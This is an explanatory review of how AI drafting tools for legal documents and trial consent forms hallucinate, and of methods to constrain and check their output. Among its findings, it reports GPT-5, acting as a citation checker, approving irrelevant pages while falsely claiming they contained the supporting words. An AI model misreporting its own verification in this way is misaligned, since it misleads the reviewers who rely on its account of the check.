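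The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, too few for firm conclusions. Das and colleagues therefore tested six of the systems on 142 further questions by an outside legal expert, 26 of which had false premises about the GDPR. All six systems hallucinated more often on the false-premise questions than on general research questions about the GDPR, although for some the difference was small. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 30.8% of its answers to the false-premise questions and 15.6% to the general ones. It hadn't hallucinated on any of the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions.

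In *Hallucination-Free?*, by contrast, the tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind. They often corrected the mistake, for example by explaining that negligence alone cannot violate the constitutional right to due process. But for these questions only, the researchers also gave credit for declining to answer if the tool said it had found no relevant sources. This is reasonable, since a lawyer would benefit from such a warning, but it makes the two results hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) also describes a serious failure, in which Practical Law accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the same-sex marriage ruling, which she joined, and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright.

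The expert's questions also changed the ranking of the systems. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 8.3% of its answers about the civil code on the benchmark but in 33.8% on the expert's questions, while the rate for GPT-4o with BM25 fell from 15.5% to 9.9%. A buyer who used the benchmark to choose between these two would have picked the one that hallucinated more on the expert's questions, although, as Das and colleagues emphasise, the GPT models generally remained better than Llama.

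Results also varied with the type of person a question was meant to represent. The table shows the share of civil code answers that contained a hallucination.

| Search and model | Legal expert | Public official | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| Embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 11.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Embeddings, GPT-5 | 31.1% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

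Three of the four systems in the table hallucinated least on citizens' questions. Das and colleagues suggest that experts' questions often lead to fewer hallucinations because they are more precise, which may be true for Llama with BM25, a keyword search. Replacing BM25 with embeddings cut Llama's hallucination rate on citizens' questions from 80.0% to 22.9%, possibly because these questions shared too few words with the code for a keyword search to find the right article.

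Software generated the benchmark's questions from the text of the law, and a legal expert then reviewed them, so even the "citizen" questions are clear and limited to a single point. Lou and Shin's warning about people without lawyers therefore applies here too, because search results depend on how a question is worded.

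## Can a model be made to follow the rules as it writes?

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and still misstate it, leave it out or cite a case that doesn't exist. Developers can reduce these errors by restricting what the model writes. Their methods range from templates with a few blanks to systems that let the model draft whole sections under detailed instructions. The strictest methods can guarantee a document's form and its fixed wording, but none can guarantee that what the model adds is true.

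### Templates

With a template, people write most of the document in advance and the model only fills in the blanks. Wang and colleagues based their consent-form study on a Stanford University template, which has blanks for the number of participants and their disease. A template can include the required registry statement word for word, so the model can't reword it or leave it out.

Templates also reduce the number of claims a model has to make. If each claim the model wrote had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a consent form with 40 claims would have a 33% chance of containing an error. If a template correctly supplied 30 of those claims, the chance would fall to just under 10%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the model would still have to fill in the details that differ between trials, which are the hardest to get right.

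Someone still has to choose the right template and decide which optional sentences apply. No one can write the risks section in advance, because every trial has different risks.

Blanks can also encourage guessing, as when an AI scribe recorded a chemotherapy drug as a patient's name. Badly designed software makes this worse. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's reply fit fields chosen by the developer. Developers must mark every field as required, so the model returns a value for each one. If a protocol doesn't give the number of visits and the field accepts only numbers, the model has to invent a number. Developers can fix this by letting the field also accept "null", meaning no value, but the model must still recognise when to use it.

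The order of the fields may matter too, because the model fills them in the order the developer lists them. It seems sensible to ask for the relevant passage of the protocol before the number of visits, so that the model can use the passage when it writes the number.

### Constrained decoding

Features like this one rely on constrained decoding, which enforces a formal rule at every step of writing. Before drawing the next token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero. It then rescales the others so that they add up to 1. An allowed token with an original probability of p gets a new probability of

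p / Z,

where Z is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens.

The rule can be a file format or a fixed list of permitted entries. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) explains how software can enforce a list by arranging it as a tree, in which entries with the same beginning share a branch. If the permitted entries are "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records", the model has to write "medical" first and then one of three endings. After "_cod", it can only write "ing".

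A developer could use the same method to restrict citations to real cases. Suppose a brief says that police must warn suspects of their right to silence, and the model has to cite one of three cases. *Miranda v. Arizona* is correct. *Brown v. Mississippi*, about confessions obtained by torture, and *Brown v. Board of Education*, about school segregation, are real cases that don't support the point. With invented probabilities, and treating each name as a single token, the process works as follows:

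1. The model gives "Miranda" a probability of 0.2 and "Brown" 0.3. Names that don't begin any case on the list get the remaining 0.5.
2. The software blocks those other names and divides the rest by 0.5, which raises "Miranda" to 0.4 and "Brown" to 0.6.
3. After "Miranda", the model always continues with "v. Arizona". After "Brown v.", it gives "Mississippi" 0.15, "Board" 0.05 and names that aren't on the list 0.8.
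4. The software blocks the unlisted names again and divides by 0.2, so "Mississippi" gets 0.75 and "Board" 0.25.

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of each citation.

| Citation | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Miranda v. Arizona* (correct) | 20% | 40% |
| *Brown v. Mississippi* | 4.5% | 45% |
| *Brown v. Board of Education* | 1.5% | 15% |
| A case that isn't on the list | 74% | 0% |

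Blocking doubles the chance of a correct citation and rules out invented cases, but the chance of citing a real case that doesn't support the point rises from 6% to 60%. Errors become less common overall but harder to catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) treats checking whether a case supports a claim as a separate task from detecting fabrications. Liu and colleagues describe five types of citation error. A list of cases with their correct references would prevent citations that match no case and names attached to another case's reference, but not wrong pages, false quotations or irrelevant cases.

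The example also shows that blocking can distort the model's probabilities. The model originally gave listed cases a total probability of 26%, and *Miranda* accounted for 20 points of that, or 77%. With blocking, its share falls to 40%, because the software lets the model write "Brown" without accounting for the fact that most continuations are forbidden. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A model writes five-digit strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, under a rule that a string starting with 0 must continue with only zeros. Seventeen strings are valid, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with step-by-step blocking it appears half the time.

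Tests on real models show the same shift from invalid answers to valid but wrong ones. In one of Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, models sorted bank customers' questions into 76 categories. Without blocking, Qwen3 8B named a real category 78.2% of the time and the correct one 48.8% of the time. With blocking, it always named a real category and was correct 56.8% of the time. Accuracy improved, but the share of valid but wrong answers rose from about 29% to 43%. For the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, blocking raised accuracy from 4.8% to 24.8% and the share of valid but wrong answers from about 2% to 75%.

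A list of every American case would be too long for current commercial products. OpenAI allows 1,000 listed values in total, and Xu and Bouyarmane's method extends the practical limit to about 100,000, but the main archives hold 6.9 million decisions. A more practical design would allow only the cases that a search has just found. The list should also include an entry such as "no supporting case found". Otherwise, when none of the cases is relevant, the software forces the model to cite one anyway.

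*LegalSearchLM* (2025) applies a similar restriction to whole passages. It searches for cases by having a model generate text, and blocks any continuation that doesn't occur in its document collection.

Guaranteeing that a cited source exists may add little for the best current models, at least for statutes. In the Thai law test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, these models almost never invented sections, but smaller models still did. Qwen3 8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited, and several Thai models of the same size invented 2.0% to 23.8%. Of the 19,815 invented citations in the study, 16,209 named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest gave a nonexistent section of a real law. A list of existing sections would block both kinds of error, but excluding repealed sections would require a separate version of the list for each date.

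### The cost of forcing a form

Forcing a model to use a particular form can make the content worse. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) found that, on two tasks, the models' most probable output under the rules was an empty string, which was valid but useless. The researchers suspected that the required structure was unnatural to models trained on ordinary language.

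*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured this effect for ten models and four formats. All six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, became less accurate on average at mathematics, science and logic problems. Requesting the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6.

When the researchers asked Qwen3 8B to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, its writing quality score also fell by 13.7 points from 51.5. The loss was still 10.1 points when they removed the markup before grading, so most of the decline was in the writing itself.

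Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or no accuracy when asked to use a particular format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, failed badly when the software also enforced a format other than JSON. With XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points, partly because it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Similarly, a model could fill the risks field of a consent form with "Describe the risks here", and a format check would accept it.

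Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting JSON had little effect, but that enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The studies may disagree largely because they tested different sets of models. Llama 3.1 8B, which lost the most, was tested only in the newer study. Qwen3 8B was tested in both and lost little from enforcement in either, about 2 points in the study by Lee and colleagues.

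Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the rule allows that answer and everything else stays the same. The citation example is consistent with this, since the chance of *Miranda* rose. In their experiments with open models, ruling out invalid answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. But the proof assumes that the model has already finished reasoning. If the rule also restricts the reasoning, they conclude that blocking can either raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that restricting the reasoning is a particular problem for models below 3 billion parameters, which may need to write out intermediate steps and have to fit them into fields designed for other software, and that this can produce a valid file with a wrong answer. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates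 Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks and found that blocking removed the errors of form but left a gap in content that depended on the model's size.

It therefore makes sense to let the model write freely first and then convert the result to the required form. When Lee and colleagues did this, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got significantly worse in two. This approach also halved the drop in Qwen3 8B's writing score. However, the model has to run twice. Another option is to train the model for the required form. In *GrammarRL* (2026), this improved constrained output by 9.8 points on average.

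### Copying from the source

A less restrictive approach makes the source's wording more probable without forbidding other words. *CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for legal text, which often repeats exact phrases because a change of wording can change the meaning.

As a model reads the source, it produces a list of numbers at each token that represents its internal state. CoCoLex stores each of these states together with the token that came next in the source. When the model writes, the software compares its current state with the stored ones. The most similar states then "vote" for the tokens that followed them, with closer matches counting for more. These votes produce a second set of probabilities, p_copy, which CoCoLex mixes with the model's own, p_model:

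p = λ·p_model + (1 − λ)·p_copy

The weight λ depends on the model's confidence:

λ = exp(−H / log|V|)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across them. H is zero if one token has all the probability and log|V| if all tokens are equally likely. The model therefore copies more when it is less confident. CoCoLex also smooths λ over recent tokens and keeps it between 0.2 and 0.8.

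Suppose a draft has reached "Your participation will last twelve", and the model gives "weeks" a probability of 0.5 and "months" 0.4. The duration in the protocol is "twelve months", so the copying probabilities are 0.1 for "weeks" and 0.9 for "months". With λ at 0.8, "months" gets 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 and "weeks" gets 0.42, so the correct word is now more probable. If the model had given "weeks" a higher probability, copying might not have changed the result.

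The formula keeps λ between about 0.37 and 0.8, so copying gets between 20% and 63% of the weight. The method may respond to confidence less than its design suggests. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, λ falls below 0.8 only if the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so copying probably gets the minimum 20% most of the time.

Santosh and colleagues tested CoCoLex on five sets of legal questions and writing tasks. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. Software scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it agreed with a reference answer (correctness) and with the passages in the prompt (faithfulness).

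| Source documents | Correctness, ordinary | Correctness, CoCoLex | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 68.2 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 81.0 |
| Australian law | 41.4 | 49.8 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| Abu Dhabi financial rules | 73.4 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| European human rights judgments | 52.8 | 60.1 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| US federal cases | 42.4 | 58.1 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

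Both scores rose for all five sources. They also rose for Saul 7B, a model trained on legal text, which started with lower scores than Mistral. Irrelevant passages also affected CoCoLex less. When the researchers increased the number of passages from three to ten on the US cases, Mistral's correctness fell from 42.4 to 35.7 with ordinary decoding but only from 58.1 to 57.0 with CoCoLex.

These scores may be inflated for a method that copies, because the reference answers for the contracts and the Abu Dhabi rules are extracts from the documents. A legal expert who rated answers to 25 human rights questions saw a smaller improvement. On a five-point scale, average faithfulness rose from 4.24 to 4.44 and correctness from 4.40 to 4.64. Copying can reduce omissions as well as misstatements. On a question about restrictions on the right to marry, the ordinary answer left out that the court does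 not apply its usual test of a "pressing social need" to this right, while the CoCoLex answer included it.

CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding. It also needs access to the model's internal states, so an organisation can use it with a model it runs itself but not with one available only as an online service. The researchers supplied the relevant documents in advance, so the results don't show what happens when a search finds the wrong ones. They also point out that the method doesn't help reconcile conflicting precedents or combine several sources. It may be unsuitable for consent forms, where copying a protocol's technical language would make them harder for volunteers to understand.

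### InformGen, a complete drafting system

InformGen, the consent-form system developed by Wang and colleagues, leaves the choice of words to the model but controls what information and instructions it gets. It works in five steps:

1. The software converts guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the research site's template into rules and instructions for each section of the form.
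2. It converts the trial's protocol to text, splits it at the headings and indexes the pieces for searching.
3. GPT-4o extracts two tables from the protocol. One is the schedule of assessments, which shows what happens at each visit. The other lists the risks of each procedure and how likely they are. Staff can check both against the original pages and correct them.
4. For each section of the form, the model writes a search query and uses the protocol's table of contents to choose which parts to search.
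5. The model drafts the section from the passages it has found, the instructions and any relevant table. It adds links to its sources so that a reader can check them.

The tables address a weakness of ordinary retrieval, which often misses details in long protocols. They also give staff a short document to correct before the model starts writing.

The researchers tested the system on 900 trials with published protocols and consent forms. They compared it with a simpler system that used the same models, ordinary retrieval and general advice on writing each section. GPT-4o judged whether each draft followed 18 rules from the FDA guidance. Two rules concern the trial's purpose, two its duration, five its procedures and nine its risks.

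InformGen satisfied nearly 100% of the rules in most cases. The simpler system did well on the rules about purpose and duration but satisfied only 82–90% of those about procedures. It satisfied 73–75% of the nine rules about risks, so its risks sections broke more than two on average. It often failed to say which procedures were experimental, and its other failures included leaving out the risk that private information might leak.

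This is a large improvement, but the comparison mostly shows the benefit of giving a model the specific requirements. InformGen had detailed instructions for each section, while the simpler system had only general advice. The impact-assessment study found a similar benefit when researchers turned the law into a list of 21 items.

InformGen scored over 85% for factual accuracy on procedures and risks, measured against key facts from the human-written forms. It beat the simpler system by about 30 percentage points on procedures and 10 on risks, but by little on duration. If each section has five key facts and the system has an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right in only about 44% of sections.

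Accuracy generally fell as protocols got longer, although less steeply for InformGen than for the simpler system. Accuracy on duration also dropped sharply for protocols with fewer than ten pages.

### Can the automated scores be trusted?

GPT-4o wrote many of the drafts and also graded them, so it might have overlooked its own mistakes. To check its grading, the researchers had people grade the drafts for 100 of the trials. On the rules for procedures and risks, GPT-4o agreed with more than 80% of both favorable and unfavorable human verdicts. On the rules for purpose and duration, agreement was noticeably lower for one kind of verdict. On the key facts, GPT-4o agreed with 79% to 96% of human verdicts, depending on the section and the kind of verdict. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as generally stricter than the human graders.

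This level of agreement is good enough to compare the two systems. If GPT-4o missed one violation in five and raised no false alarms, a measured violation rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 2.5%, far below the simpler system's rate for risks. But GPT-4o is less useful for approving an individual form, since a violation it misses could be a serious risk left off the form.

In a sample of 100 trials, human graders confirmed that InformGen was better than the simpler system, but they found more errors than the automated test of all 900 trials had. InformGen's factual accuracy on procedures was 75%, compared with 30% for the simpler system. The simpler system's compliance on procedures and risks was only about half of InformGen's. That gap is wider than in the full test, possibly because graders could now mark a rule as partly satisfied.

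### What human correction added

For 20 trials, Wang and colleagues also had people correct the schedule and risk tables before InformGen drafted the sections. With GPT-4o, factual accuracy reached about 90%, 15 to 30 percentage points higher than the simpler system's.

The paper isn't consistent about the size of this benefit. Its abstract gives an accuracy of over 90%, compared with 57–82% for the simpler system, while the discussion gives a range of 80–95%. More importantly, the test compared InformGen with human help to the simpler system without it, so the difference combines the effects of the better software and the human corrections. The clearest sign that the corrections themselves helped is in the duration section, where InformGen barely outperformed the simpler system when it ran automatically but did much better once people had corrected the tables.

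Correcting the tables also makes it easier to find what a draft leaves out. Links to sources help a reader check what the draft includes, but they can't reveal omissions. With ordinary retrieval, a reviewer may have to read the whole protocol to find a missing risk, but a reviewer using InformGen can compare the draft with the risk table, provided that the table is complete.

### Why compliant forms still contained errors

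InformGen's drafts could satisfy nearly all the rules and still get facts wrong because most of the rules only require the form to cover a subject. GPT-4o judged compliance from the rule and the draft, without a reference form, so it could pass a form that gave the wrong number of visits.

A draft can also satisfy a rule while leaving out important details. Under the FDA guidance, a form need not list every possible risk if the list would overwhelm readers. A judge could reasonably pass a form that describes six risks but omits a seventh that was one of the key facts in the human-written version.

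Other errors began before the model started writing. The software sometimes misread the protocol, and a wrong entry in a table can lead to a clear, compliant and well-sourced sentence that is false. Some protocols were also ambiguous about how long active participation would last.

The test covered only four sections of the form and mostly cancer trials. The researchers also extracted rules on confidentiality, alternative treatments and the right to withdraw, but they did not test drafts of those sections. They used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes when reading tables and adding up weeks.

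Developers could avoid some of the remaining errors by giving the model less to write. Once staff have checked the schedule, ordinary software can count the visits, add up the weeks and insert both figures into a template. The model would then write only the explanations, such as what a procedure involves and what its risks mean for the volunteer.

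## Can software catch the errors after the text is written?

Even a tightly controlled draft can misstate a fact or leave one out, so organisations often run checking software over the finished text. A database lookup catches nearly all invented cases, and good models detect most claims that contradict their source. Software is worse at detecting claims that don't appear in the source, or required content that is missing from the document. The table compares four kinds of check.

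| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Invented cases; names attached to another case's reference | Real cases that don't support the point; overruled cases |
| Entailment check | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't contain | Errors in the source; omissions from the draft |
| Model judge | Broken rules and missing content, if its instructions cover them | Requirements that nobody listed |
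| Rules as code | Breaches of conditions that somebody can spell out | Breaches of a rule that was translated wrongly |

### Looking up citations

The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Its lookup service finds every citation in a text, matches the valid ones to opinions, and marks the others as invalid or ambiguous. When the service launched, a program could send it about 50 pages at a time, and the database held nearly ten million citations (Free Law Project, 2024). The database now holds 18,119,492, according to the Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

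A lookup can also expose a real reference attached to the wrong name. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model cited 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A case missing from the database may still be real. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that relies on CourtListener. The tool flagged all the invented citations, but also real cases that had only a Westlaw number and others whose names the brief had abbreviated. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged only 25%, because it more often searched for the case elsewhere first.

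Both models worked as agents that could run searches and read opinions over many steps. The researchers tested whether agents could find all five types of citation error, including false quotations and misrepresented holdings. They measured recall, the share of errors found, and precision, the share of warnings that were correct. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%, so most of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%.

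GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Long documents would be harder to check. The test excerpts contained a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

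A simple lookup also can't show whether a case is still good law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that commercial services called citators track which cases later courts have overturned, and that the Free Law Project is still building a free one. To catch a real case cited for the wrong point, Hicks recommends reading the case carefully.

### Checking claims against their source

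An entailment check tries to automate comparing a draft with its sources. Software splits the draft into claims, pairs each claim with its source, and uses a model to judge whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

PARCEL, the benchmark presented in *When Citations Mislead?*, tests this on 3,396 claims about 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. A model wrote the claims in the style of the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decisions support a quarter of the claims. Half of the claims contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. The remaining quarter are unsupported because they add a plausible detail, a precedent or an argument that is not in the decision. Seven models each received the full decision and one claim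 at a time.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Unsupported claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

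On average, the models accepted 15.4% of the unsupported claims and 4.3% of the contradicted ones. One likely reason is that a model can find a contradiction in a single sentence but has to check the whole decision to establish that something is missing. Another is that models fill gaps with knowledge from their training. For example, one claim said an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the traffic law that the defendant broke, but most of the models accepted the claim because that law does cover leaving the scene.

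The benchmark counts that answer as an error, although a practising lawyer might not object to the claim. The same reliance on memory is dangerous when the model's memory is wrong or out of date. Invented precedents were the hardest unsupported claims to detect, and accuracy on them averaged 72%. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to prepare the example claims and apparently to write the others.

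Models did much worse in *Is this Citation on Point?*, which used real citations from court opinions and briefs. Each model received a paragraph and the page it cited, and had to classify whether the page supported the point. When the test replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the 14 model set-ups caught 93–100% of the errors. When it kept the case and changed only the page, they caught 37–61% of the errors in opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The true rates may be a little higher, because some substituted pages probably did support the point.

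The models seem to have accepted pages that were merely on the right topic. In one example, a paragraph quoted a ruling that courts must analyse statements in context. The substituted page discussed competition among Atlantic City casinos, but GPT-5 approved it and supplied a supporting sentence that wasn't on the page. In roughly two thirds of the cases it missed, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page expressly contained the necessary words, so a reviewer who trusted these explanations would be worse off than one who had no checker.

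An ordinary text search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed, provided it allowed for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. When GPT-5 missed an error in a paragraph that contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Telling GPT-5 to check the page more strictly raised its detection rate in opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised the share of sound citations it flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%.

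Even a perfect entailment check would pass a claim copied from an outdated protocol, and it would miss omissions. To find omissions, the software has to check the draft for each required fact.

### Judging a document against a list

A model judge can catch errors by grading the text against a list of rules or facts, as GPT-4o did for InformGen's consent forms. The quality of the list matters a great deal. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws planted in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest kind to detect. The models found 31% of the omissions when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when given a list of error types. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. When asked specifically about omissions, they found 90% but flagged half of the sound chains. A judge will probably also miss a risk left out of a consent form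 if the risk isn't on its list, although a missing risk isn't the same as a missing step in an argument.

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes software of the same name that checks a chatbot's replies on Indian consumer law for false statements. For each reply, the software fetches twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used and summarises the conversation so far. A model then lists possible hallucinations and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5, and the software discards those rated below 4. This last step removes flags on harmless remarks, such as an offer of further help.

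The researchers tested it on 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts. The better version had a recall of 94% and a precision of 54%. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HalluDetect scored 68.9%, while two existing detectors scored 46.5% and 43.5%, each with a precision of about 30%. HalluDetect's recall may be overstated, since the human reviewers worked from its output and could have overlooked the same errors. In one false alarm, it flagged an email address that wasn't in the legal documents but that the user had typed earlier in the conversation.

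A checker can also trigger corrections. Anaokar and colleagues built a version of the chatbot that edits each reply before sending it. By HalluDetect's count, this reduced hallucinations from 0.82 to 0.45 per reply. But the number of simulated conversations with at least one hallucination barely changed, falling from 18 of 30 to 17.

Compliance is harder to grade than truth because experts disagree about it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of compliance with the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, some of them deliberately defective. Three people with legal training and ten models scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that it complied.

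Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human scores. Its score was within one point of the human median on all but seven excerpts, and its agreement with the median was 0.863, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a similar scale. The model's higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than the experts, because taking the median reduces the effect of any one expert's habits. One expert was habitually strict and another lenient, and on one excerpt the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

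Some judges were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the human median and only 1.7% below it. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient, but its scores then agreed less with the experts' overall. In a compliance check, leniency is worse than harshness because it lets defective documents through. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that judges can be too lenient by treating partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole requirement. Such a judge could pass a risks section that mentions dizziness but not kidney damage. The study also found that judges can be too strict, demanding things the list didn't require.

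Small tests can make a judge look perfect. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, report that their judge for Canadian and Quebec law separated every compliant text from every non-compliant one. They tested it on only 15 texts, labelled by one person, a limitation they acknowledge. A judge that was wrong 18% of the time would still get all 15 right about one time in 20. The judge also received the same short summary of the law for every text, so its verdicts must have depended heavily on the model's training.

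### Turning rules into code

A fourth approach has a model translate the law into a program once, and then runs the program on each case. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, illustrate this with Article 26(2) of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. It requires organisations that outsource the handling of personal data to disclose the contractor's details and keep them accessible at all times. As a program, the rule has three parts:

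1. The rule applies if the organisation controls personal data and has outsourced its handling.
2. The organisation complies if it has disclosed the contractor's details and people can look them up at any time.
3. There is a violation if the rule applies and the organisation doesn't comply.

In one case, a government agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. When a model judged the case directly, it concluded that the agency had complied because the agency had disclosed the information. The program checks timing separately and reports a violation, because nobody could have looked up the details in June 2020.

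GPT-5 writes the program and a list of questions, and a second prompt scores the result for up to ten rounds of revision. For each case, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, answers the questions about who did what, when and where, and ordinary software combines the answers. The researchers tested the system on three laws. For the Korean law, they used 406 real decisions by the Korean regulator. The precision figures in the table are calculated from F1 and recall.

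| Law | F1, small model asked directly | F1, best rival method | F1, Code-as-Auditor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85% | about 98% |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 75% | about 52% |
| Korean privacy law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 | 80% | about 42% |

The method clearly helps a small model, which is useful for an organisation that has to keep its documents on its own computers. But on the Korean law, which has the most conditions and cross-references, more than half of the violations it reported were wrong. The gain over large models is also small. On two other legal tests, the system was 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary model, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

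If the translation is wrong, the program repeats the mistake in every case. A version of Article 26(2) without the words "at any time" would approve every late disclosure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rounds of revision ensure that the program is well formed, but not that it preserves the law's meaning. More revision doesn't solve the problem, since the F1 score on the Korean law was 16.3 points lower after 14 rounds than after ten. But a lawyer can read the program, find the missing condition and correct it for all future cases, which isn't possible with a judge's unexplained opinion.

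Rules that need judgment are harder to translate into code. Article 34(1) of the Korean law requires organisations to tell people about a data breach "without delay". In one case, an organisation notified people soon after its investigation ended, but the police had reported the breach four months earlier. The program can determine the date on which the duty began. Four months is plainly too long, but the program can't settle whether four days would be. Somebody has to choose a limit, or the program has to use a model to decide, which brings back the uncertainty the code was meant to remove.

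When a case record doesn't settle a question, the system defaults to finding no violation, as a tribunal would if the accuser had to prove the charge. A check of consent forms needs the opposite default, because a form that doesn't mention a foreseeable risk is defective. Staff can still use the unanswered questions as a list of what to look for.

### Withholding doubtful passages

Software can also abstain, by leaving out or flagging passages that are likely to be wrong. Models tend to guess because ordinary tests reward guessing. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to change this with instructions alone. They told models to state their confidence, to follow principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and to expect 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer only if its chance of being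 right, p, is above 70%, since p − (1 − p) has to exceed 0.4.

The table shows what happened when GPT-5 mini answered questions about often obscure facts. It converts the published rates into numbers per 100 questions.

| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 97 | 45 | 52 |
| I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 |
| Answers with the highest stated confidence only | 56 | 38 | 18 |
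| Told to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 29 | 23 | 6 |

With GPT-5 mini, I-CALM removed 32 wrong answers and nine right ones. Coverage, the share of questions answered, fell from 97% to 56%, and the error rate among the answers given fell from 53% to 36%. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy and that followed the point scheme would have had an error rate below 30%, so GPT-5 mini was still overconfident. A simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage for GPT-5 mini, but did worse for the other two models in the main comparison.

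How much text to withhold depends on whether someone will fill in the gaps. If so, 44 gaps may be acceptable in exchange for 32 fewer errors, but otherwise the withheld passages become omissions. The experiment covered only short questions with a single answer, and Zong and colleagues leave longer texts with many claims to future work.

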